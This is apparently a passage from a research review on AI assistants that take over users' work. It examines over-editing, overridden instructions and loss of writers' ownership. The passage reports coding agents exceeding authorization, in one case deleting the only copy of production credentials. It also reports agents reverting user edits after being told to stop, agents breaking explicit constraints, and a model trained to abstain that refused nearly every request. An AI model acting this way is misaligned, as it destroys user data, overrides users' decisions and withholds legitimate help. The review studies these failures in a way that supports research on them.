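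Li and colleagues varied the share of conversations with missing information for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and kept everything else the same. The middle column below shows the model's accuracy when the information is spread over several messages, as a percentage of its accuracy when all the information comes at once. The last column shows how often the model held back from answering when it couldn't yet solve the problem.

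| Training | Accuracy kept over several messages | Held back when information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| Accuracy reward only | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| Abstention reward in 10% of conversations | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| Abstention reward in 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| Abstention reward in 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Training on accuracy alone made the model better at combining information from several messages and somewhat worse at waiting for it. This is the most direct sign in these experiments that a success reward can lead an assistant to do the whole job too soon. The drop is only 5.6 points, in one model, and Li and colleagues give no margin of error. The rise to 68.4% is much too large to be due to chance, and it took only one conversation in ten. With too many such conversations, the model learned to abstain from almost everything.

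In the accuracy-only version, no problem stayed incomplete, so abstaining at the end was never correct. ColBench likewise has no tasks in which the user reserves a decision. Training an assistant to abstain when information is missing would not fill this gap, because an assistant that has all the information about the restaurant bill lacks that reason to abstain, even if the woman wants to write the rounding rule herself.

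### Charging for the user's time

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained an assistant to need less from its user. In each round, the assistant asks a question, writes a draft or submits its last draft. Before it shows a draft, it predicts the user's reply, and if the prediction is a complaint, it revises the draft first. The reward is

*R* = task score − 0.01 × (0.5 · turns + 0.1 · user's words + 0.4 · assistant's words)

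where each quantity in the brackets is a fraction of a set maximum, and tokens stand in for words. In coding and writing the maximum is six turns, so an extra turn costs about 0.0008, plus a little for its length.

The penalty per turn is small compared with a task score between 0 and 1, but the training algorithm divides each reward's difference from the group average by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose four conversations all produce a perfect function, three of them in three turns and one in two. Ignoring any other effect of length, the shorter conversation gets an advantage of +1.5 and the others get −0.5 each. These advantages would be the same if the penalty were 0.08 per turn. So once an assistant succeeds reliably, even a tiny penalty can determine what it learns next.

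Zeng and colleagues first used this reward on a model with a plain prompt and no prediction step. In coding, the model's score rose from 34.0 to 48.9, and its conversations settled at an average of 2.01 assistant messages, ending with the first complete program. This fits the strategy of asking once and then writing everything, which had the highest value in the bill-splitting example. In writing, the assistant produced a full document in its first message, although the prompt required it to ask questions first. The model already did this before training, and training didn't change it.

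The versions with the prediction step behaved differently and still asked questions when rewarded for success alone. When Zeng and colleagues trained one only on the task score, questions made up 27% of its decisions in coding and 39% in writing. When they added the charge and trained the predictions, the shares were 3% and 33%. Without an untrained model for comparison, though, it's unclear whether the success reward made the assistant ask more or less.

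In coding conversations where the user replied at all, the penalty alone reduced the average number of replies from 3.29 to 2.78, with no clear change in the task score. In writing, the average barely changed. Zeng and colleagues also tried a bonus that kept the assistant's choice of action more varied. With the bonus, the assistant asked more questions and had a lower task score in all six comparisons.

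Zeng and colleagues count fewer replies as a benefit, and they are one for a user who only wants the result. The prediction step could even protect a decision the woman has already made, if the assistant foresees that she will object to decimals. But if she hasn't decided yet, the predicted reply is the assistant's own choice attributed to her. Zeng and colleagues see this danger where the user has information the assistant lacks, and say it should then ask. Their coding prompt, however, also tells the assistant not to ask about "implementation choices you can reasonably make yourself", and the choice between cents and decimals could easily count as one.

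### How the simulated user shapes the lesson

An assistant trained with a simulated user can only learn to respect the wishes that user expresses. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* isolates the simulated user's influence by changing only the simulator. Three simulators were models prompted to role-play a user, and a fourth was trained on the user's side of real chatbot conversations. Each was used to train the same 3-billion-parameter assistant, with two language models' ratings of the conversations as the reward.

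The assistant trained with the simplest role-player scored 88.5 out of 100 when talking to that role-player and 72.9 when talking to the simulator based on real users. The assistant trained on real users' language scored 88.7 and 82.5, respectively. The difference between the assistants grew as conversations got longer. Using a larger model to role-play the user did not significantly improve results, but using a larger model trained on real conversations did.

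In the study, 283 people then wrote with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with the simplest role-player over the untrained one 50.6% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained on real users' language over the untrained one 58.1% of the time, and over the one trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time.

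This fits poorly with the 17.6% gain in satisfaction that Wu and colleagues found with their own role-playing simulator. The two studies used similar writing tasks but different models and rewards, and Wu and colleagues had each person rate a single assistant instead of choosing between replies. CollabLLM's reward for interactivity may explain part of its gain. Success with a role-playing simulator is still weak evidence about how an assistant will treat people.

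A more realistic simulator helps reduce takeover only if it includes users who want to keep something for themselves. The instructions for the role-playing users in these experiments mostly describe the opposite kind of user. Wu and colleagues tell theirs to minimize effort and make vague requests. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the user only reveals the next piece of the problem. Zeng and colleagues give the most extreme instructions. Their simulated programmer must say that it has no further requirement if it has no specification for a detail. Their simulated writer must say that it doesn't mind or will "leave it to the AI" if asked about something its notes don't cover.

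The woman's rounding rule is a detail of that kind, since she hasn't settled it yet. These simulators would let the assistant choose the rule as soon as it asked, and the assistant would learn that it can make any decision the user hasn't made. None of these instructions gives the simulated user a decision they want to make themselves. A simulator trained on real conversations might have picked up such wishes, since some people tell a chatbot which part they will write themselves, but the comparison of simulators didn't measure this.

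Simulated users could also report displeasure that doesn't affect the artifact. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators that privately rate the assistant from 1 to 5 after each reply and note whether it followed instructions. Assistants trained with these ratings as rewards were about as good as those trained with separate judge models, with less than half the computation. In principle, such a user could give a low rating to the reply that replaced cents with decimals, even if the function later passed.

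However, the ratings can only be as reliable as the conversations they were based on. Naous and colleagues had another model infer the ratings and reactions from chat logs, and it classified about 85% of the users' reactions as neutral. A user who dislikes a decision but accepts it without complaint would probably look neutral too.

### A test that would isolate the cause

A convincing experiment would start with tasks in which the user's decisions are known. For example, the user might have chosen to store money in cents and said she will write the rounding rule herself. The tests should accept both cents and decimals, because if they rejected decimals, the assistant would have to follow her choice to pass. The simulated user must be able to write code, because otherwise the assistant could not leave the rounding rule to her.

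The researchers would then train two copies of one model on the same tasks, with the same simulated user and no per-turn penalty. One copy would get a terminal success reward, and the other would get the same reward plus a preservation term. They would compare how many user decisions each copy and the untrained model override on new tasks.

Comparison with the untrained model is as important as comparison with the copy trained with the preservation term. If the success-only copy overrides more decisions than the untrained model, training on success has made takeover more common. If only the copy with the preservation term differs from the untrained model, that term works, but the success reward left an existing tendency unchanged. A third copy, trained on something unrelated to the artifact, such as formatting, would help rule out side effects of reinforcement learning in general. Each copy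 would also need several training runs, since a single run can drift by chance.

Of the experiments here, the one by Li and colleagues comes closest in design to a test of task takeover. It compares an untrained model, a version trained on accuracy alone, and versions with an added reward for holding back, all on the same kinds of problems. To test takeover, the problems would need to leave out decisions that belong to the user instead of information. Zeng and colleagues also have a version trained only on the task score, but they count questions and replies, and their simulated users have no part of the task they want to keep for themselves.

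Sun and colleagues found that training agents only for success made them worse at following users' communication preferences. This comes closer to measuring task takeover, although those preferences weren't about the artifact. A correctness-only ablation in code repair comes closer still, because it measures changes to existing code.

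## Coding assistants that rewrite or override the user's work

Coding assistants often change working code unnecessarily. When developers push back against a coding agent, they most often complain that it broke an explicit instruction. Both behaviors can override the user's decisions. The evidence below comes from finished models and logs of their use, so it bears on whether assistants take over, but only weakly on whether a terminal success reward causes them to do so.

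### Repairs that change too much

Over-editing is changing more of existing work than the request requires. It is hard to measure on ordinary tasks because the smallest sufficient change is unknown. To create tasks where it is known, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, put one or two small bugs into each of 400 short, working Python functions. One such bug was a "less than" where the original had "less than or equal to". The functions came from BigCodeBench, a benchmark that supplies a reference solution and tests for each task. Reversing the bugs gives the smallest fix, which changes a single token in half of the tasks and never touches more than two lines.

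Their main measure is excess edit distance. The edit distance between two versions of a function is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer version puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. If *C* is the broken function, *G* the smallest fix and *M* the model's version, then

excess edit distance = *d*(*M*, *C*) − *d*(*G*, *C*)

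Suppose the bill-splitting function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The smallest fix has a distance of 1/100, or 0.01. A model that corrects the token and also adds 60 tokens of input checks makes 61 edits and produces a version 160 tokens long. That version's distance is 61/160, or about 0.38, so its excess is about 0.37. A model that corrects only the wrong token has an excess of zero.

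The measure agrees well with developers' judgments. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of successful repairs without knowing which models had written them. When most of them judged one repair more faithful to the original code, that repair had the lower excess 96.9% of the time. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, though, about 18% of the clear cases were reasonable alternative fixes rather than needless work.

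In one task, Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models the same function, five times each, with an off-by-one error in a single line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input validation, data type conversions, handling for missing values and a step that resampled a curve. The one-line fix passed the same five tests. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task didn't require a rewrite.

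To find out what models add, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the 530 successful repairs, from five models, that had an excess of at least 0.5. One repair could get several labels.

| Kind of over-edit | Share of heavy cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Adding JSON parsing and checks for unusual values when one condition was wrong |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | Replacing a simple count with new dictionaries and loops |
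| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Writing one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Added features | 23.6% | Adding scatter points, average lines and a legend to a plot |
| Backup resources | 3.2% | Adding a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

Some of these changes are closer to takeover than others. An extra check usually leaves the user's choices in place, although she has to read it and decide whether it is safe. Rewriting the data flow discards the way she organized the work. Changing the output format is the clearest override, because other programs may depend on the old format. It resembles the switch from cents to decimals in the bill-splitting function, which also passed the tests. But these functions came from a benchmark, so no real user had made the choices that the models discarded.

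### Habit and ability

Zhu and colleagues then added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request, which had originally ended "Fix and complete my function." Across 50 settings, which included some models both with and without extended reasoning, the mean excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131 and the pass rate rose by 2.3 points. The excess fell in all 50 settings, and the pass rate rose in 40.

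The size of the change depended on how much a model over-edited to begin with. The table shows four of the models, all with reasoning turned on.

| Model | Excess, original request | Excess, asked to keep code | Pass rate, original request | Pass rate, asked to keep code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
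| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 91.2% | 93.0% |

The models were able to make smaller repairs when asked. Their pass rate also went up when the edits got smaller, so correct code didn't require the large edits. Zhu and colleagues conclude that over-editing is a default behavior and not a limit on what models can do, which seems right for short functions. A firmer instruction worked even better on one small model, Qwen3-14B. Limiting it to three changed lines cut its excess editing from 0.123 to 0.024, with almost no change in its pass rate.

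On average, about two thirds of the excess remained. Both versions of the request also used the word "complete", which may have invited additions, since a model told to complete a function could reasonably treat the function as unfinished.

The excess also varied with the kind of bug. It was largest, at 0.353, for errors in where a slice of a list begins or ends, even though the models fixed 87.4% of them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a small error can look like evidence of a deeper problem, such as a missing check, so the model treats the surrounding code as suspect. A user who makes one small error might then lose several unrelated choices.

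The habit could have come from imitating finished programs, from preference training, or from success rewards on other tasks. Those rewards could have produced it if hidden tests checked unusual inputs and extra checks in the code sometimes turned a failure into a pass. The prompting result is compatible with all three explanations, so it doesn't show where the habit came from. The same paper's training experiment tests the role of the reward more directly.

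### Larger patches and necessary code

When an agent fixes a reported bug in a large project, the smallest possible fix is usually unknown. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) instead checked whether each part of a patch (the full set of changes an agent or developer submits) was necessary. They collected 7,660 patches written in GitHub Copilot's command-line agent by 18 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. All of the patches had passed their tasks' tests.

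Goel and colleagues divided each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, reverted one block at a time and reran the tests. A block counted as needed if the tests failed without it. The *necessity* of a patch's code is the share of its code blocks that are needed. If a patch to the bill-splitting program has four code blocks and three of them are needed, its necessity is 0.75. Goel and colleagues also graded human developers' patches this way. Comparing against those patches is fairer than expecting every block to be needed, because people also write code that the tests don't need.

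Most of the patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, where the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer had. This ratio overstates how much the models over-edited code, because most of the difference came from tests. Goel and colleagues counted an edited block as extra if it was in a test file or if the tests didn't need it. Of the extra edits, 61% were tests, 13% were documentation and only 21% were code. Counting code alone, the median model changed 0.86 times as many lines as the developer.

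Agents' code was also about as necessary as developers' code, averaging 0.887 against 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models scored significantly higher than the developers, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, scored lower. These averages are high partly because a patch with only one code block automatically scores 1, and half of the developers' patches had only one. Among patches with several blocks, developers averaged 0.729 and agents about 0.75.

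Many developers would probably welcome the added tests. When Goel and colleagues put small artificial bugs into the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. Adding useful tests is still a decision about the project, and some developers may have wanted to write their own. But the benchmark doesn't record what they wanted, so counting every extra test as takeover would be a mistake.

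### What the stricter check changes

A block of code can serve a purpose that the tests don't check. Goel and colleagues therefore had a language model write short scripts that called the code in blocks the tests didn't need. They ran the scripts on the agent's patch, the same patch without the block, and the developer's patch. Under this stricter check, a block also counts as needed if the developer's patch behaves like the agent's patch with the block included.

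The comparison then reversed, with agents' necessity rising to 0.925 and developers' to 0.970. Part of the reversal follows from using the developer's patch as the standard. Any block of the developer's code that changed the scripts' results counted as needed, since the patch always agrees with itself, while an agent's block had to match what the developer had chosen to do. When Goel and colleagues counted every change in behavior as needed, whoever made it, agents were slightly ahead again, at 0.978 against 0.970.

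Agents wrote little code that did nothing. They more often wrote code that changed the program's behavior in a way that the developer's patch did not, and this distinction matters more for takeover than either average. Such changes made up 44.6% of the 3,559 agent blocks that the tests didn't need and the scripts could check, or roughly one in ten of all the code blocks that the agents wrote. The developer might have been happy with some of these changes, or might never have thought about the cases they covered. In each case, though, the agent alone chose how the program would behave, and the tests didn't check that choice.

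The agents also changed parts of the program that the developer had been able to leave alone. About 18% of their code blocks were outside every function that the developer had edited. Some of these blocks were necessary for the agent's own way of solving the problem, so a different location doesn't prove over-editing.

Some over-editing in large projects may come from a lack of ability, not only from habit. Goel and colleagues asked models to review finished patches and remove every code block they couldn't justify. Under the stricter check, 65.7% of the blocks the models removed were unneeded, but they found only 35.5% of all the unneeded blocks. The paper also cites work by Luo and colleagues in which asking for minimal changes barely helped on whole repositories. It is fairly easy to tell which code a fix requires in a ten-line function, but it can be difficult in a large project.

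Agents wrote 83% of the unneeded code while making what they presented as the fix. About 4% came from steps in which the agent was exploring the code or testing an idea, so a tool that deletes leftover debugging code would remove very little.

### Success and necessity across models

Goel and colleagues also studied 932 patches from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. Most of the tasks involve adding features, and code made up 58% of the extra edits. Agents' code was again about as necessary as developers' (0.797 against 0.785).

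On DeepSWE, however, models that solved more tasks tended to write less necessary code. The rank correlation across 17 models was −0.59, where −1 means the two rankings are exactly opposite and 0 means they are unrelated. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was only −0.10, which is too weak to distinguish from no relationship.

The DeepSWE result doesn't establish that heavier training on success makes models add unnecessary code, because it compares finished models that differ in many other ways, including their size, their training examples and the preferences their developers trained them on. The share of tasks a model solves also doesn't measure how much success training it received, since a larger model might solve more tasks with the same training. If a company also trained its strongest models to give thorough answers, those models could solve many tasks and add unnecessary code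 even if the success reward had no effect on their editing.

The 17 models aren't independent cases either, because several come from the same family and probably share training methods. Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, for instance, both had low necessity on both benchmarks. The correlation doesn't seem to arise only because stronger models solve harder tasks that call for more code, since it was still −0.52 when Goel and colleagues compared models on the same tasks.

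Extra code could also help an agent succeed. Suppose a feature request has three plausible readings, and the hidden tests check one of them. An agent that builds support for all three is more likely to pass than one that picks a single reading, and the code for the other two counts as unneeded. A success reward would favor this strategy if it worked often enough. The strategy might help less with bug fixes, which would fit the weak correlation on SWE-bench Verified, but this is only a guess about why the benchmarks differ.

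Models with similar success rates can leave very different amounts of unneeded code. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 80.6% of the tasks and left an average of 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 81.4% and left an average of 1.23. A high success rate on those tasks evidently doesn't require as much extra code as Gemini wrote.

### Overridden instructions in real sessions

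The study by Tang and colleagues gives the best available picture of what developers object to. It analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, combining conversations that developers had placed in public GitHub repositories with the sessions in SWE-chat. Unlike benchmarks of finished patches, these sessions include users who can object.

A language model first read each session and listed possible episodes of pushback. A second pass checked whether quotations from the session supported each one, and discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates. This helped because the first pass had often flagged an agent's unrequested work even when the developer never complained about it. Two experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

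Of the episodes in which something visibly went wrong, Tang and colleagues classified 38.3% as violations of an explicit constraint, the largest category, and 10.2% as self-initiated overreach, in which the agent went beyond the request. An episode could belong to more than one category. These percentages don't measure how often the problems occurred across all sessions.

Overreach is the closer of the two to takeover. In one session, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the slides' proportions. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in landscape. In other sessions, agents treated a small task as permission to add infrastructure or change the architecture.

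The constraint category is more mixed. In one case, a developer wanted a minimal database change, to allow empty values in one column, and got a full migration workflow, which clearly overrode the developer's choice. But the category also includes agents that kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to, which is almost the opposite of takeover. The 38.3% figure therefore overstates how often developers complained about constraint violations that were also takeover.

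In some violations, developers asked for minimal scripts and agents added checks for data the program had already validated, which resembles the defensive habit that Zhu and colleagues found. Tang and colleagues attributed only 4.9% of constraint violations to an agent's defaults overriding a stated preference, and 73.7% to a general failure to follow an instruction the agent had clearly received. But the larger category covers violations with no more specific explanation, and human annotators agreed on the cause of an episode only 65% of the time. Defaults could therefore have contributed to more than 4.9% of violations.

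### Opposite trends from 2025 to 2026

Between February 2025 and April 2026, constraint violations grew as a share of all episodes, while self-initiated overreach shrank. The rise was statistically clear in both code editors and command-line tools. The fall was statistically clear overall, but not in command-line tools alone.

Over the same period, the number of problems per user message fell, so the rising share of constraint violations doesn't establish that agents broke constraints more often. For example, if 1,000 messages once led to 40 complaints about broken constraints and 60 about other things, and later led to 30 of each, constraint violations would have grown from 40% to 50% of complaints even though their number fell by a quarter.

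The opposite trends also count somewhat against the simplest version of the takeover thesis, which is that success training makes agents do more and more of the job unasked. If that were happening, we would expect overreach to make up a growing share, but its share has fallen. The fall doesn't rule out such an effect, because developers may have changed how they use agents.

Constraint violations made up 49.5% of episodes in command-line sessions and 32.3% in editor sessions. Overreach made up a smaller share in command-line sessions (7.8%) than in editor sessions (11.5%). People often use command-line agents for broader tasks, which leave less work that counts as out of scope and may come with more rules that an agent can break. But the two groups also used different agents on different kinds of work, so the type of tool may not explain these differences.

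Developers prompted most of the recorded corrections. Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution. The agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back in 91.5% of those, and without pushback in about 3%. Most of the episodes outside this group have no recorded ending, so these figures can't show how often developers gave up and accepted a choice they disliked.

### When the user's own edit is wrong

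Developers also change the code while an agent is working. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Touch* that users made changes in 59% of SWE-chat sessions. They built a benchmark to test what agents do when such a change conflicts with finishing the task.

The benchmark's main test uses 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For nearly all of them, a separate coding agent prepared a plausible but wrong edit of about seven lines. The tests fail while this edit is in place, even if someone adds the correct fix. When the agent being tested reaches the relevant code, the benchmark inserts the edit, and a simulated user sends a message saying they made it. This can happen up to three times. The simulated user plays someone who believes the edit is correct, and in the third message insists that the agent stop reverting or rewriting it.

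Across nine models, the average share of tasks solved fell by 7.7 points. The loss ranged from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. In a comparison of seven models, helpful edits changed the share by an average of only −0.1 points, so the interruption itself probably did not cause the loss.

Tan and colleagues examined 526 failed runs on tasks that the same model had solved without the edit. In 63.3% of them, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Models that revised or removed the edit more often in these runs tended to lose less from the intervention (rank correlation 0.80). Claude Opus 4.8, which lost only 1.8 points, typically undid the user's edit with version control and then rewrote that part of the code.

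These results are good news for anyone who wants the bug fixed, but they also mean that agents that undo a user's work after being told to stop score higher on the benchmark. A company that used the same tests as a terminal success reward would be rewarding that behavior.

Whether undoing a user's edit is help or takeover depends on what the edit conflicts with. Suppose the woman with the restaurant bill changes her function to round every share up. Three people splitting $100.00 would each pay $33.34, for a total of $100.02, and her test, which checks that the shares add up to the bill, would fail. The edit conflicts with her own goal, so an assistant would help by showing her the two extra cents and proposing a correction.

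Now suppose she edits the function to charge the spare cent to the last person, while a hidden test checks that the first person pays it. Her edit does what she wanted, but the test fails. If the assistant undid her edit to pass the test, that would be takeover. The test fails in both cases, so a reward based on it can't distinguish a user's mistake from a user's decision.

The user's agreement matters even when her edit is a plain mistake. If the assistant silently removes the edit, her program won't work the way she thinks it does. A short message about the failed test would let her make the correction or approve it. If she still wanted to keep the edit, the assistant could leave it in place and report that the test fails. It would not have taken over, although the task would count as a failure on the benchmark.

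The benchmark does not allow for this kind of agreement. The simulated user is instructed to be confident and not to express uncertainty, so even a clear explanation of the error is unlikely to change the user's mind. The benchmark is therefore a useful test of whether agents can deal with conflicting code, but a poor test of whether they deal with the user well. Tan and colleagues suggest that future training should reward agents for working out what the user intended and asking when necessary, so that they neither accept every user edit nor automatically revert it.

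The 63.3% also shouldn't be read as respect for the user's wishes. In a smaller experiment with four models, inserting the edit without a message lowered success by 1.0 to 9.5 points. The message alone had little consistent effect, and adding it to the edit didn't consistently lower success further. Each condition had only one run, but the pattern suggests that many agents kept the bad code because they failed to recognize the conflict, not because the user had asked them to. Such agents might also overlook an edit that records a real decision.

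### Acting without permission

Coding agents sometimes go beyond what the user has authorized, even when the request is harmless. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In one scenario, a user asked for help tidying a folder, and three of four agent products deleted the only copy of some production credentials. Depending on the model, agents took out-of-scope actions in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which let them act fairly freely, and in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Product design therefore seems to matter a great deal, and so does the request. In a set of matched scenarios, Claude Code overstepped in 17.1% when the request didn't state what the user had authorized, and in none when it did. Exceeding permission overlaps with task takeover, but either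 can happen without the other. An agent can read private credentials without making any decision about the artifact, and an agent with full permission to edit the bill-splitting function can still write the rounding rule that the woman had reserved for herself.

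## Control, authorship and ownership in AI-assisted writing

Writers tend to feel less ownership of a text when an AI has helped write it, even if they asked for each suggestion and like the result. AI models can also change a writer's meaning while editing a draft, sometimes when asked only to correct the grammar. The studies that found these effects didn't compare assistants trained with different rewards, so they can't show whether a terminal success reward causes them.

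### How writing differs from code

Most writing has no equivalent of a unit test. A teacher or a judge model can grade an essay's quality, but the grade doesn't measure whether the essay makes the argument its writer believes in. Wording also matters more than it usually does in code, where functions that return the same results can often replace each other. Two letters of condolence with the same content can read very differently, and the person who signs one may care a great deal about its exact words.

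A single edit can improve a text and also make it less the writer's own. A quality score, such as the one in CollabLLM's document task, would measure only the improvement.

Control over the writing process, authorship, psychological ownership and legal ownership can also exist without one another. Suppose the developer of the bill-splitting program has to announce it on her company's website. She tells an assistant what each paragraph should cover, the assistant writes the sentences, and she approves them one by one. She controlled the process because nothing went in without her consent, but authorship is divided, since she chose the content and the assistant chose the words. She may feel little psychological ownership because the post doesn't sound like her, and her employer probably holds any legal rights that exist.

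People sometimes claim authorship of a text that doesn't feel like theirs. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (Joshi and Vogel, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which people signed postcards that an AI had written. The senders felt little ownership of the messages, but they didn't list the AI as an author. According to *Vibe Interventions* (2026), a study of AI tools for changing habits, psychological ownership can develop through feeling in control of something, knowing it well and investing oneself in it. Approving finished sentences gives a person some control over a text, but requires little knowledge of it or investment in it.

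### Writers who asked for every suggestion

The experiment in *Who Owns the Text?* gave its 176 participants a good deal of control. Each wrote three texts of at least 200 words, in varying order: an email proposing a business partnership, written without AI; a proposal for a product feature, written with AI suggestions; and a cover letter, written with suggestions from "Emma", an AI persona that the researchers introduced as a style and tone coach.

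GPT-4o suggested one sentence at a time, only when writers requested it, and the suggestion stayed gray until they accepted it or kept typing. For half of the participants, the model also personalized its suggestions by summarizing the style of a sample of each person's earlier writing and trying to match it.

After each task, participants rated how much they owned the text, how responsible they felt for it, how personally connected they felt to it, and how emotionally connected they felt to it. The ownership score is the average of these four ratings. All scores below range from 1 to 7.

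| Task | Help from AI | Ownership, not personalized | Ownership, personalized | Satisfaction, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | None | 5.6 | 5.7 | 4.8 |
| Proposal | Suggestions | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Cover letter | Suggestions from "Emma" | 4.3 | 5.2 | 5.6 |

Writers felt less ownership but more satisfaction in both tasks with AI help, and they found these tasks about 0.9 points less demanding. Text they accepted from the AI made up roughly 30% of their final drafts, and they made about half as many edits as they did in the email. They could refuse every suggestion, but evidently neither this nor calling the AI a coach kept the text feeling like theirs.

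The main weakness is that nobody wrote the same kind of document with and without help. People may feel less attached to a product proposal than to an email, whoever writes it, so the AI may not have caused the whole drop. The comparison between personalized and ordinary suggestions is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to those groups at random.

Personalization raised people's sense of ownership by 0.43 points on average. Most of the gain came from the cover letters, where it was almost 0.9 points, and the smaller gain in the proposals could be due to chance. People with personalized suggestions felt more ownership even though they accepted more AI text, by about five percentage points, and so wrote a smaller share of their texts themselves.

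This would be a problem for anyone who used felt ownership as a reward, because an assistant could raise the score by imitating the user's voice while writing more of the text. It's also unclear how reliable the effect is. *Vibe Interventions* cites earlier work in which people felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but not when the text was merely personalized. *GhostWriter* (Yeh, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) describes an editor that let writers correct the AI's description of their style and mark passages they liked or disliked. Writers found the controls useful, but according to Joshi and Vogel, ownership got the lowest ratings of anything the study measured.

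### What writers mean by control

Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025), in *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, interviewed 18 writers, half of them professionals, after each had spent 15 minutes writing with an AI. For every participant, the AI added up to about 100 words to the end of the text, and only the interface differed. Some participants asked for text in a chat window, some had menus and sliders, and some had a single button with a sparkling quill on it.

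The interviews revealed three kinds of control. Writers have *explicit control* when they direct the AI with buttons, menus or other settings. They have *implicit control* when their own earlier text steers what the AI writes next. They have *process control* when they can work in their usual way, for example by deleting and rewriting sentences as they go.

A writer can be free to reject an assistant's text and still lose another kind of control. One novelist in the study writes partly to let his subconscious surprise him, and long passages from the AI got in the way of that. He could delete them, but by then he had already read a continuation that wasn't his own, which is too late for a writer who works this way.

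People can also feel in control when they aren't. The menus and sliders, with labels such as "Tone" and "Creativity", had no effect on what the AI wrote, but five of the six people who used them described them as important points of control. An assistant that ignores its users could therefore score well on a survey of whether they felt in control.

Participants also disagreed about what made a text theirs. Non-professionals tended to say it was the ideas, while professionals put more weight on style and wording. Others went by effort, including one who wanted to be able to say he had "sweated it out". If an assistant rewrites every sentence of the announcement but keeps all its points, a developer who cares about the ideas might lose nothing she wanted to keep. The same treatment might take over the work of a poet who cares about the wording.

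In *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms*, Reza, Thomas-Mitchell and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 writers about each stage of their work and found a similar division.

| Stage | Writers who care most about content, such as academics | Writers who care most about form, such as novelists |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Keep the ideas and goals, accept help with structure | Accept starting ideas and help with outlines |
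| Turning ideas into prose | Accept a draft based on their own ideas | Keep decisions about sentences |
| Reviewing | Accept corrections to grammar and clarity | Keep deliberate breaks with convention |

The researchers compared these wishes with 109 papers on AI writing support from 2018 to 2024. Of the 62 systems in those papers, 37% were for what the researchers call active co-writing, in which the AI produces substantial text for the final document. The share was 50% among systems for creative writing, although creative writers were the group that most wanted to write the sentences themselves. Some interviewees wanted to switch the AI off so that they could concentrate, but none of the systems allowed this during normal use. The comparison is only approximate, because a single researcher classified the systems and there were few interviews.

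Personalization would make things worse for some of these writers. A professional screenwriter told Reza and colleagues that an AI trained to copy their style would leave them feeling "a little violated". Some participants in the cover-letter experiment may have reacted the same way, even though the average result was a gain.

### How much of the text a person wrote

Research from before 2025 partly supports the idea that people feel ownership in proportion to the share of the text they wrote. Reza and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues in which the two rose together, though Lee and colleagues regarded their result as preliminary.

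Joshi and Vogel tested the idea by controlling how much people wrote. They asked 31 participants for short stories of 150 to 200 words. Each person wrote one story alone and had GPT-3.5 write three others from prompts of different lengths. The similarity column shows how close in meaning the person's own text was to the finished story, where 1 means identical.

| What the person wrote | Average words written | Similarity to the story | Ownership (1 to 7) |
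|---|---|---|---|
| A three-word prompt | 3 | 0.27 | 1.80 |
| A prompt of 50 to 100 words | 67 | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| A prompt of 150 to 200 words | 160 | 0.59 | 4.57 |
| The whole story | 171 | 1 | 6.29 |

People's sense of ownership rose with the number of words they wrote, but it differed by 1.7 points between the two bottom rows. People wrote nearly as much in both and found the two tasks about equally demanding, so the amount of work can't explain the gap. With the longest prompts, people supplied as many words as the story needed, and the model still replaced them with its own. In a second experiment, even longer prompts brought no further gain in ownership.

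The length of the AI's suggestions also affects ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Dhillon and colleagues in which AI suggestions lowered writers' sense of ownership, and paragraphs lowered it more than single sentences did. Reza and colleagues add that the paragraphs improved the quality of the writing. If this pattern holds generally, rewarding an AI for the finished text would favor the longer suggestions, which reduce ownership the most.

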